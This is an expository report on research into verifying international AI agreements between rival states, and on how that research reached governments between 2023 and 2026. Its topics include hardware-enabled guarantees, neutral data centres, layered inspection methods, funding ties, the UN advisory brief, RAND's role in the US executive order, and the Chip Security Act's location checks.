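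The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes two main kinds of agreement. For example, two states might agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. In a verification-based agreement, the guarantee processors would count the operations and report the total. A state could still break the limit, and the other would then have to decide how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processors would enforce the limit by stopping any run that reached it.

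Enforcing rules on the chip avoids disputes over how to punish violations, but whoever controls the rules could disable another country's chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require all the approving parties, or possibly a large majority, to agree to every rule change. Each update would expire after a time, so no device could keep using old rules. A baseline set of rules would serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. Aarne and Petrie also modelled whether states would stay in such an agreement and found that it could be stable, although the model is simple and treats each state's choice as all or nothing.

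Both kinds of agreement depend on each side believing that the other hasn't weakened the device. States could adapt an existing security chip, but manufacturers designed those for commercial customers, who face less capable attackers. They could design a new one together and make each other justify every choice. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because the builder could leave a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips. They thought duplicating parts might raise the extra cost from about 5 to 10 per cent, which they considered tolerable.

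Aarne and Petrie wanted an international body to oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund had told applicants in 2024 that FlexHEGs would remove the need for central chip registries. They also expected national intelligence agencies to look for attempts to get around the system. FlexHEGs would reduce what inspectors need to see inside a data centre, but states would still need other ways to find out which data centres exist.

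### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues also preferred to put new verification hardware outside the AI chip. Advanced chips are so complex that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it. A new on-chip feature might also need the cooperation of firms such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take years to replace old ones. A device that only records network traffic can be much simpler. Older factories could make it, perhaps with both sides watching. Harack and colleagues thought states might design, build and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work.

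Their scheme works as follows:

1. The two sides inspect the data centre together and fit the recording devices to its network. Cameras and later inspections confirm that no other network equipment is in use.
2. The devices produce cryptographic commitments to the data, which work much like the hashes in Shavit's scheme.
3. The state under inspection sends the data itself, including the code and settings, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
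4. Computers there check that the data matches the commitments. They then test whether the work followed the rules, and the other state can keep the content of its tests secret.
5. Only the results leave the building.

In another version, the confidential computing features of existing chips produce the commitments. This could start sooner, but a determined state might break those features. Harack and colleagues suggested running both versions at once, so that a weakness in one would not necessarily compromise the other.

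The neutral data centre is probably the hardest part to build. Neither side would trust all the hardware inside it, and Scher and Thiergart thought overcoming this might take years of collaboration. Harack and colleagues listed a plan for such a centre among the research still to do. The estimate of several months therefore covers the recording devices but not the complete scheme.

The two sides would also have to decide who runs the tests. Baker and colleagues compared three options. Software written in advance reveals the least, but its developers have to foresee every way of cheating. Human inspectors can follow up suspicious results, but they remember what they see. An AI system could also follow up suspicious results and then have its memory wiped, if such systems became reliable enough.

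Harack and colleagues judged how well states could verify different agreements in 2025 and how well they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
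| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons and other mobile devices are much harder to cover, which Harack and colleagues attributed to technical limits and political sensitivity. Their scheme relies on chips that stay in a building where inspectors can examine the wiring and install cameras. A drone carries its chip into the field, and its owner has strong reasons to hide how it works. Aarne and Petrie were more hopeful, including sensitive military facilities and computer-controlled machines among the things FlexHEGs could help verify.

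### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divided verification into four tasks. Inspectors need to confirm that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large hidden collection of chips exists. They found six "layers", each a group of similar methods that could in principle carry out all four tasks.

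The on-chip layer uses security features in the AI chips. Each chip would sign a record of what it ran, and its firmware would stop the owner from skipping or deleting the record. This would expose false declarations and secret work on known chips, with less guesswork than any other layer. The weakness is the chips' security. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable features of Intel and AMD chips in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after production, and Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

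Network taps copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips. If the sample doesn't match the traffic the declared work would produce, the declaration is false or the chips are also doing something else. Baker and colleagues regarded FlexHEGs as closely related to this layer. Taps can work with existing chips, but only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors have the key. To capture all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign connecting hardware that manufacturers often package with the chips.

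Analog sensors, the physical monitors that Longview also wanted, could reveal that chips were using more power than the declared work needed, or that the work was taking suspiciously long. The sensors can't confirm what the work was, so trusted chips elsewhere would repeat parts of it as a check. The main problem is precision, because if the measurements were accurate to within 10 per cent, a data centre with 20,000 H100s could hide 60,000 chip-days of computing a month. It could complete a secret run of 10²⁵ operations, which needs about 290,000 chip-days, in just under five months.

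The other three layers rely on people. In a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared and would regularly meet inspectors in person, so they could report any kind of violation. Interviews might catch employees who did not intend to reveal anything but whose accounts didn't match. Baker and colleagues did not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. The last layer is national intelligence. Countries with weak intelligence services would have to rely on stronger ones, for example by trusting the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States.

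These layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a state could use a much smaller group of loyal staff, especially if AI took over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggested that automated engineers could be required to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would also be potential whistleblowers.

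States need several layers of verification partly because any one of them might fail. If each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it only 1.6 per cent of the time. In practice, a state with tight control over its staff would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence at once. If those three always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would rise to about 6 per cent.

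The layers can also strengthen each other. To insert a flaw into a chip, a state needs engineers and factory staff, any of whom might reveal the plan. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that many people in a manufacturing company would normally know about a change to an existing chip design. Baker and colleagues expected the technical layers to remain easy to evade until researchers made substantial progress. They reported that most of the specific problems had received little or no work by early 2025.

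### One training run in a hidden data centre

Suppose a state promises to declare every training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, then trains such a model in a month on 10,000 H100s in an undeclared building. Each report would approach this case differently.

Scher and Thiergart would not count on finding a data centre with 10,000 H100s. By their estimate, the chips need about 13 megawatts, and around 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. A state could also generate the power itself, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce far more than that. They thought a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

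Inspectors would look for missing chips instead. If the state had moved 10,000 of its 200,000 registered chips to the hidden site, 5 per cent would be missing. Inspectors who asked to see 45 chips at random would then have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. The state might bring chips back before a visit, so Scher and Thiergart also wanted cameras and guarded exits. They estimated that the register could be ready within a year and the guarded exits within two.

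With FlexHEGs, the result would depend on the kind of agreement. If the devices only recorded violations, the state could keep them disconnected and nobody would receive the evidence. If they enforced rules, they could stop the run even though no one knew about the building, unless the state managed to break thousands of them. Aarne and Petrie expected that states could expand a basic system fairly quickly but gave no date. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. They allowed about another year to produce a simpler version that only checks location and fit it to existing chips.

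The recording devices and neutral data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues would not detect the 10,000 chips, because they cover only work in known data centres. Harack and colleagues left the search for hidden sites to satellite images, intelligence and other methods that a state can use alone. States already have these methods, whereas the full system for data centres was expected to take a few years. If training can be scattered, as Harack and colleagues assumed, the search is harder because the state hiding the chips could divide them among many small buildings.

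Baker and colleagues would use random checks to track chips from the factory until their destruction, which should work even if the state scattered them. Taps and sensors in declared data centres would not detect chips kept elsewhere. Satellite images might help, but they considered these too easy to evade to count as a layer of verification. A state might build data centres under water, for example, though few companies know how to do that, so their staff could become a source of information. Baker and colleagues did not estimate in years how long the methods would take to build, but they thought states could introduce the ones based on people at short notice.

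The six layers offer less redundancy against a hidden data centre than their number suggests. The technical layers depend either on keeping track of chips or on chips that refuse forbidden work. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that refusal adds only partial redundancy, because someone first has to find the chip factories and perhaps the older chips. The remaining protection comes from people and intelligence gathering.

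All four approaches are weakest against chips that the state bought before the agreement and never declared. These chips would be missing from the register and have no FlexHEG. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips at a few million and urged governments to start tracking them early. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for 2026 was 20.2 million. The definitions may differ, but the number of chips inspectors would have to trace has clearly grown greatly, while no treaty has required a register.

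### The shared authors

Three people were authors of more than one of the four reports.

| Author | Reports | Employer at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Onni Aarne | FlexHEG report (Petrie and colleagues; Aarne and Petrie) and Harack and colleagues | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
| Miles Brundage | Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues | AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute |
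| Aaron Scher | Scher and Thiergart and Harack and colleagues | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |

The overlap is small, since only three people worked on more than one report, and the MIRI, Oxford and RAND reports alone have 32 different authors. Each of those three people worked on the Oxford report and one other.

In their acknowledgements, Scher and Thiergart thanked Harack, Baker, Petrie, Kulp and Heim for comments or discussion. Baker and colleagues thanked Harack, Scher, Thiergart and Aarne in theirs. Scher and Thiergart also took much of their description of compute accounting from a forthcoming paper by Baker, and their description of FlexHEGs from a 2024 draft by Petrie, Aarne and others. Baker, Harack and Scher later attended the same UN roundtable.

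Some of the money also came from the same donors. RAND listed Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn among the supporters of the centre that produced its report, and said that donors had no influence over the findings. Tallinn had also paid for much of the work on building FlexHEGs.

Agreement among these reports is most convincing where it rests on evidence from outside the group. They all express doubt that existing commercial security features would withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues supported this with interviews, including several with hardware security specialists, and with published attacks on chips, which even a reader who distrusted every author could check.

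The shared optimism about data centres has much weaker support. Harack and colleagues expected that states could verify rules on computation there within a few years, and Scher and Thiergart's MIRI report gave similar times for many of the necessary tools. But Scher worked on both reports, the MIRI estimates were quick guesses, and nobody had built the neutral data centre. Baker and colleagues said only that states could "eventually" verify compliance if research went well, in a working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review.

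Despite their shared authors, the reports disagree about how long verification hardware would take. Harack and colleagues thought off-chip devices might take only several months, whereas Scher and Thiergart allowed one to three years for sensors alone. Baker and colleagues warned that the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware. Scher and Brundage each contributed to two reports that differ on this point. The Oxford and RAND reports both state that their authors don't necessarily agree with every claim, so it isn't clear which estimate either would defend.

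Testing prototypes would settle such differences better than more reports by the same people. Baker and colleagues proposed building and piloting the devices, then inviting intelligence agencies or contestants in an international competition to break them before mass production starts. They also found that many of the computer security experts they interviewed normally worked on different threats. Those experts can usually trust at least one of the chip designer, the manufacturer, the data centre's owner and the user. Under a treaty between rivals, all four might work together to deceive the inspector.

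## 2023 to 2025: how the research reached governments

Between 2023 and 2025, people who studied verification advised a UN board, spoke at summits, commented on draft American rules and met Chinese scientists in unofficial talks. Some people from the same organizations took government jobs. All this gave them access to officials. Its two best-documented effects were in the United States, and neither involved an agreement with another country. RAND helped write an executive order on AI, and lawmakers took up the idea of checking where AI chips are.

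### The UN brief

In June 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a six-page brief on verifying frontier AI after holding a roundtable with 15 experts. Five of the experts (Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager) co-wrote the verification reports of 2025. All but Baker co-wrote the Oxford report (Harack et al.), which came out a month after the brief, so the board heard many of the field's arguments before most governments could read them.

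A sixth participant, David Dalrymple, also reviewed the brief, as did Nora Ammann. Dalrymple and Ammann had developed a hardware proposal, the FlexHEG, with Petrie and Aarne. The other nine participants included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of AI, and academics who had no part in the verification reports.

The board suggested neutral data centres, as Harack and colleagues did. It also described future hardware, very similar to a FlexHEG, that could prove or enforce any property of a computation, perhaps even if a state tampered with it. It cited the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, the 2024 paper on computing power and three CSET publications, so work by the early university groups also reached the UN.

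#### What the board recommended

Nobody can yet examine the inside of a model reliably enough to prove anything about it to a rival, so the board looked for facts that outsiders could check, such as how much compute a developer has, where the chips are, and whether the developer followed its declared safety tests. It named four ways to check them: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware mechanisms, and whistleblower protection.

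Most of the brief deals with compute. The approach that the board considered feasible with existing technology was a reporting system:

1. A developer notifies its government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model.
2. The company that supplies the computing power checks the notification before giving the developer access to large numbers of chips.
3. Governments could later add licences, so that only certified developers from participating countries could obtain that much compute.

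The system would at first cover only large training runs. The board compared it with the checks that banks make on customers and airlines make on passengers. It did not address the political difficulties, which are considerable. A company that trains models in its own data centres would be checking its own notification, and a state with a secret project could tell its data centres not to report it. The board did warn that developers could rent chips in another country to avoid controls.

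The board was interested in hardware mechanisms because they might work where rivals can't agree on an auditor, but the mechanisms would first need better protection against tampering. Several countries would also have to examine the designs for backdoors, and someone would have to stop smugglers from diverting or altering chips on the way to data centres. The board therefore suggested starting with self-reporting and cryptographic records while engineers developed the hardware.

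Experts' estimates of what it would take to build hardware that rival states could use ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The optimistic estimate looks too low even by the standards of people who want to build the hardware. An essay by a co-author of the FlexHEG report, published by the Washington think tank IFP, made the case for a FlexHEG-like device to American policymakers. It called for about $30 million over three years to develop a mature prototype, test it in realistic conditions, and reach agreement on industry standards. Chip companies would then still have to finish the design and manufacture it.

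#### What happened to the brief

The brief carries a disclaimer that it represents the views of the board's independent scientists and not necessarily those of the UN. It places no obligation on any state and contains no request for states to begin negotiations.

It did influence another UN document. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, cites the brief and describes verification as essential for turning voluntary principles into "credible, coordinated action". ITU compared verification with the checks in arms control and climate agreements, but added in a footnote that the parties might be developers instead of states. The idea spread within the UN system, but with a looser meaning than Harack and colleagues had given it.

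### Summits and ITU meetings

Trager had been making a similar case to governments for at least a year. In May 2024 he spoke on two panels at the AI summit in Seoul, which South Korea and Britain hosted. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) describes his proposal for an international system in which AI developers and the companies that supply their compute would report to governments.

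His main argument concerned developers who might split a training run among suppliers in different countries. Each supplier would see only its part, and each government might conclude that the run fell below its threshold. For example, if countries regulated runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, a developer could divide a run of 3 × 10²⁵ equally among four suppliers, and each would record only 7.5 × 10²⁴. Governments that compared reports could add the parts together.

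Trager acknowledged that customers would worry about confidentiality and that governments would want exceptions for national security. He suggested that suppliers report only metadata, such as how much compute a customer used. He noted that suppliers could already detect illegal cryptocurrency mining without inspecting everything their customers did. The security exceptions are harder to accommodate because they might exclude the military and intelligence projects a rival would most want to know about.

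The Seoul summit ended with voluntary safety commitments from companies, and no international reporting system followed. The UN board's later proposal closely resembles Trager's, and he attended the board's roundtable, but the board attributed the idea to a range of computer scientists.

Later that month Trager moderated AI Governance Day at ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, where digital ministers met researchers and campaigners. His Oxford group had helped ITU plan the day. Organizers have some influence over which subjects ministers discuss, though this programme covered AI governance in general.

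At the 2025 summit, Trager led a series of discussions on verification. According to ITU, they covered help for countries that want to test AI systems, best practices and standards, and institutions for international cooperation. Testing is useful because a country needs it to check another country's claims about a model. But ITU's list doesn't include counting chips or finding hidden data centres, which dominate the research on rival states. The broader definition of verification probably made it easier to discuss in a UN forum, since a country can agree to better testing without agreeing to inspections.

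The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) makes more ambitious claims about the Oxford group's influence. It credits the group with shaping debates in the UN, the EU, Britain and the United States. It also reports that the group's affiliates hold senior positions at the EU AI Office and the UK AI Safety Institute, and that the group held an official dialogue in India before the 2026 AI summit there. These are good examples of access, but the school, which has little reason to understate its own impact, doesn't identify a law or an agreement that changed as a result.

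Governments were more receptive to shared scientific assessments. In July 2024 the Oxford group and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened experts to discuss who should write them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, reported on the options. Britain already led an international report on AI safety, which had a narrow scope and a short mandate, and the UN was planning its own. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Ho and colleagues had proposed such a body in 2023, along with another that might monitor compliance. States created only the scientific panel, which does not need access to data centres.

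### Unofficial talks with Chinese scientists

The Safe AI Forum's International Dialogues on AI Safety gave researchers a way to engage with China. Diplomats call such talks "track two", meaning that the participants don't represent their governments and can explore ideas without committing anyone to them. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe had pointed to the role of expert networks in nuclear arms control, and the dialogues took a similar approach.

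At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries signed a statement asking governments to support independent research on AI safety and verification. Russell, who later attended the UN roundtable, was one of the conveners. Prominent scientists from both China and the United States had publicly endorsed work on verification, but this did not mean that their governments would accept inspections, and neither had announced an agreement to do so by the end of 2025.

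The effect of such talks is especially hard to judge. A Chinese scientist might persuade an official in private, and the official would have no reason to say so. The same secrecy makes it easy for organizers and donors to overestimate what the talks achieve.

### RAND and the American executive order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required companies to report on the training and safety testing of powerful models. It also required reports on computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

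Countries in an agreement would need such declarations from each other, so the order was a possible first step, although it applied only within the United States. Its threshold for clusters was too high to cover the worked example of 10,000 H100s.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, particularly for its fourth section. The story, summarized in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), connected RAND's role with more than $15 million it had received from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics worried that such funding might lead RAND to focus on catastrophic risks at the expense of racial bias and copyright. They also thought rules about distant dangers might suit the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the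 same donors.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to do research on important subjects and share it with policymakers. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. It later told Fox News that its president, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in writing the order. Matheny had told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a major executive action that he expected the following week.

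These statements could both be true, because RAND's staff could have written drafts without Matheny's involvement. They don't show how much of RAND's wording the White House kept.

Members of Congress also objected. *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body*, a December 2023 DailyAI article, describes a letter from the House science committee. The committee was concerned that research from groups such as RAND might influence the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was required under the order to study how to test AI models.

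In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to Matheny demanding an explanation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz said the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress the month before it was issued. He also objected to Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic. In much of the letter, he accused the Biden administration of wanting to censor Americans with RAND's help.

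Cruz's comparison with the testimony supports the view that RAND had influence, but it doesn't prove that RAND originated the ideas, since other experts were making similar recommendations. He also inaccurately called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic, so critics had reason to ask about conflicts of interest.

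RAND's part in the order is well documented, and RAND has acknowledged it. There is much less evidence that donors decided what RAND should recommend. Open Philanthropy's gifts let Matheny choose the projects, but a donor can influence an organization's work without giving instructions if it can choose a leader who shares its priorities.

#### MIRI's comments

MIRI used a more open route. American agencies often publish draft rules and guidance and invite anyone to comment. According to MIRI's *Technical Governance Team*, the team responded to three of these invitations:

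- To the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, it commented on a proposed rule to put the order's reporting requirements into practice.
- To the US AI Safety Institute, it recommended less optimistic language about preventing the misuse of powerful models, and more emphasis on how uncertain tests of their abilities are.
- To NIST, it proposed adding the risks of misaligned AI to its guidance on generative AI.

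The first comment was the closest to verification, since a government can't make a reliable declaration to another state if it doesn't know what its own companies are training. But none of the proposed documents set up checks between states. Submitting a comment required no special influence, and MIRI's list doesn't identify any changes the agencies made in response. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had put the reporting rule into force.

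### Fellows and officials

The dispute about RAND followed another about staff in Congress. In October 2023, a Politico investigation found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a summary in *Fortune* (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*).

Then-Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of defence, state and homeland security. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner.

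Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of them had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. It received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work temporarily in government.

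Horizon replied that it doesn't "take or advance particular policy positions", and that the host offices decide what fellows work on. It had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. A person close to the institute told the *Examiner* that fellows held a wide range of views, and some had publicly criticized the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considered the arrangement a conflict of interest, because fellows could work on laws their funders had a stake in.

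Congress has few technical specialists, and an office that wants one may be unable to pay for one without outside funding. But a funder can influence policy by choosing which kind of specialist to make available, even if it never asks for anything. That influence can last. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge presents this as a success to attract donors, but a critic could cite it as grounds for concern.

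The fellows' known work on chips concerned export controls. One supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at BIS. Senator Jim Banks, who also hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with it. None of these examples involved an agreement with China.

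Senior officials also moved between the same institutions. Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he then used the 1970 law to hire Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

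Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his White House work. Buchanan said that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The *Examiner* itself cautioned that his and Matheny's ties to CSET didn't mean that its donors dictated their views.

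CSET's work on the chip supply chain could reach the White House through its former staff, who used their expertise there for export controls and not for verification.

### How location checks reached Congress

Treaty inspectors and export control officers both want to know where AI chips are. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and IAPS, presented the idea of security features on chips to American policymakers. It argued that export controls were inadequate on their own because, to work, they had to cover so many countries and products that they would hurt American companies and encourage buyers to look for other suppliers.

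IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* then examined one such feature. GPS is unsuitable because equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals, and methods that rely on phone masts or wireless networks are also insecure. IAPS preferred timed signals, which give a location to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. It used real signal times to illustrate how a regulator might check an owner's claim about a chip's location, taking Japan and China as its example.

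The method can fail if the regulator underestimates how fast signals travel. If ordinary internet traffic covers 100 kilometres in a millisecond, a signal that takes four milliseconds to reach a chip suggests a distance of 400 kilometres. But an owner with a private fibre-optic line might achieve nearly 200 kilometres a millisecond, so the chip could be almost 800 kilometres away. The regulator can avoid this error by always assuming the fastest possible signal, but each measurement then rules out less territory.

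IAPS distinguished locating any chip securely anywhere in the world, which still posed unsolved problems, from the easier task of showing that a chip was outside a restricted country. It thought manufacturers should probably add the second capability as soon as possible. Export control needs only that capability, but a treaty register would need more.

The treaty research contributed to the proposal. IAPS suggested combining location checks with the central chip registry that Shavit and Baker had proposed in 2023. It expected this to make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state actors, but a treaty would need to guard against cheating by states.

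The idea then moved quickly from think tanks to Congress.

| Date | Step | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | CNAS and IAPS recommend security features on AI chips | National security, including better export controls |
| 2024 | IAPS publishes its study of location checks | Detecting smuggled chips |
| December 2024 | CNAS proposes further hardware mechanisms | Enforcing export controls |
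| May 2025 | Members of both houses introduce the Chip Security Act | Preventing smuggling to China |
| July 2025 | The White House includes location checks in its AI Action Plan | Keeping chips out of "countries of concern" |
| March 2026 | A House committee approves the Act by 42 votes to 0 | Preventing smuggling |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to attach the Act to the annual defence bill | Restricting China's access to chips |

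The December 2024 CNAS paper focused on the difficulty of enforcing export controls against shell companies. In May 2025, eight House members introduced a bill that would require manufacturers to include location technology in AI chips before exporting them, Nellis reported for Reuters. Senator Tom Cotton had already introduced a Senate version. In May, O'Gara and colleagues also presented location checks as support for export controls. The checks could let honest owners prove that they hadn't passed their chips on.

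Lawmakers already wanted to stop chips from being smuggled to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months. BIS had too few staff to follow every shipment. The think tanks offered a way to narrow the search for smuggled chips, and their papers probably influenced how lawmakers acted more than whether they acted.

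#### The campaign and the objections

Groups worried about catastrophic AI risk supported the bill with commercial and patriotic arguments. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group linked to the Center for AI Safety, argued that location checks would let American companies export more chips and keep the country's lead in AI. The IFP essay similarly argued that more advanced hardware would make wide exports safe. These arguments made sense in Washington, but they would have given Chinese officials little reason to trust the devices.

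Nvidia didn't endorse the bill. It could already collect some of the necessary data, but feared foreign customers would stop trusting its products. Two industry associations called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a technical review first. Others doubted that manufacturers could comply within the 180 days the bill originally allowed, since major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute answered that Nvidia's chips already contained the necessary secret key. The article disclosed that the institute was a donor to the publisher of *Transformer*.

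The cost was also uncertain. IAPS first estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reported a later IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new servers that would each cost about $25,000 a year. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, and renting might cost less. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the value of the smuggled chips.

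Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips as the bill advanced. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches". Locating a chip by timing a signal requires neither, but IAPS had discussed disabling chips whose location a regulator couldn't confirm. Although the bill didn't require this, the research gave some basis for China's suspicion about what location checks might lead to.

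#### What Congress kept

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Its main sponsor in the House was Bill Huizenga, a Republican. His office said in a press release, *UNANIMOUS*, that the bill is meant to detect and prevent smuggling.

Accounts differ on what the committee's version would require. Asianet Newsable, summarizing a release from another House committee, reported that the bill made location checks compulsory. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that companies would not have to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. It also said that some existing business practices could count as security measures and that the commerce secretary could waive parts of the rules. If that account is right, the bill gained support partly by weakening the requirement that had interested verification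 researchers.

By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the defence package, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the final text with few changes. Both houses still had to pass the package. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim as tagging every exported chip "so we can tell what country it goes to".

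Location checks entered legislation through export control. A treaty could later use the same technology, and inspectors might learn from its use how often signals fail or owners cheat. But a regulator designing a system to catch smugglers has no reason to give China any control over it, or to make it accurate enough for a register of data centres.

### What governments did not take up

Governments did not act on most of the proposals for checking agreements between states in these years. By the end of 2025, no country had agreed to let foreign inspectors count its AI chips, and no international body kept a register of them. The reporting system that Trager described in Seoul and the UN board endorsed as technically feasible remained a proposal, as did the certification body he and his colleagues designed in 2023.

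Lawmakers gave workload attestation even less attention than chip location. The Chip Security Act concerns who has a chip and where it is, so a government could enforce it perfectly without learning whether anyone had used the chip to train a dangerous model. Britain paid for some of the more ambitious research through ARIA. In the United States, IFP was still trying to persuade the government to fund a programme.

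The proposals that advanced furthest required the least from other countries. A president could sign an executive order, and Congress could regulate American chips, without asking China. Scientific assessments need international cooperation but no inspections. Inspections and jointly controlled hardware need a rival's consent, which the researchers could not obtain by persuading officials in Washington alone. Export control may not be a lasting route. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks make sense as policy only while the United States wants to restrict China's access to chips.

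## 2026: new demand, new groups and new money

Before 2026, few companies or governments had asked for tools to verify AI agreements. In July, people at the leading AI companies asked the US government to support such tools, and in September the United States and China opened official talks on AI. New groups also began to offer verification methods, most of them designed for checking companies. These methods may not work on states, which don't have to answer to courts, insurers and regulators the way companies do.

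### The July letter

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. Amodo, which had received the largest single FlexHEG grant, took this as a case for verification technology that would let the United States and China slow down together without trusting each other. The company develops such technology, so it had a commercial reason to read the letter that way.

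OpenAI staff helped write the 2020 report on verifiable claims, but its recommendations were mostly for developers, standards bodies and researchers. The 2026 signatories wanted the government to help build tools for slowing their own industry, though their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank that had earlier argued for a FlexHEG-like device, responded with a detailed plan, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist, Khan and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. They thought the evidence pointed to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They therefore looked for measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never came, and that would not put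 cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

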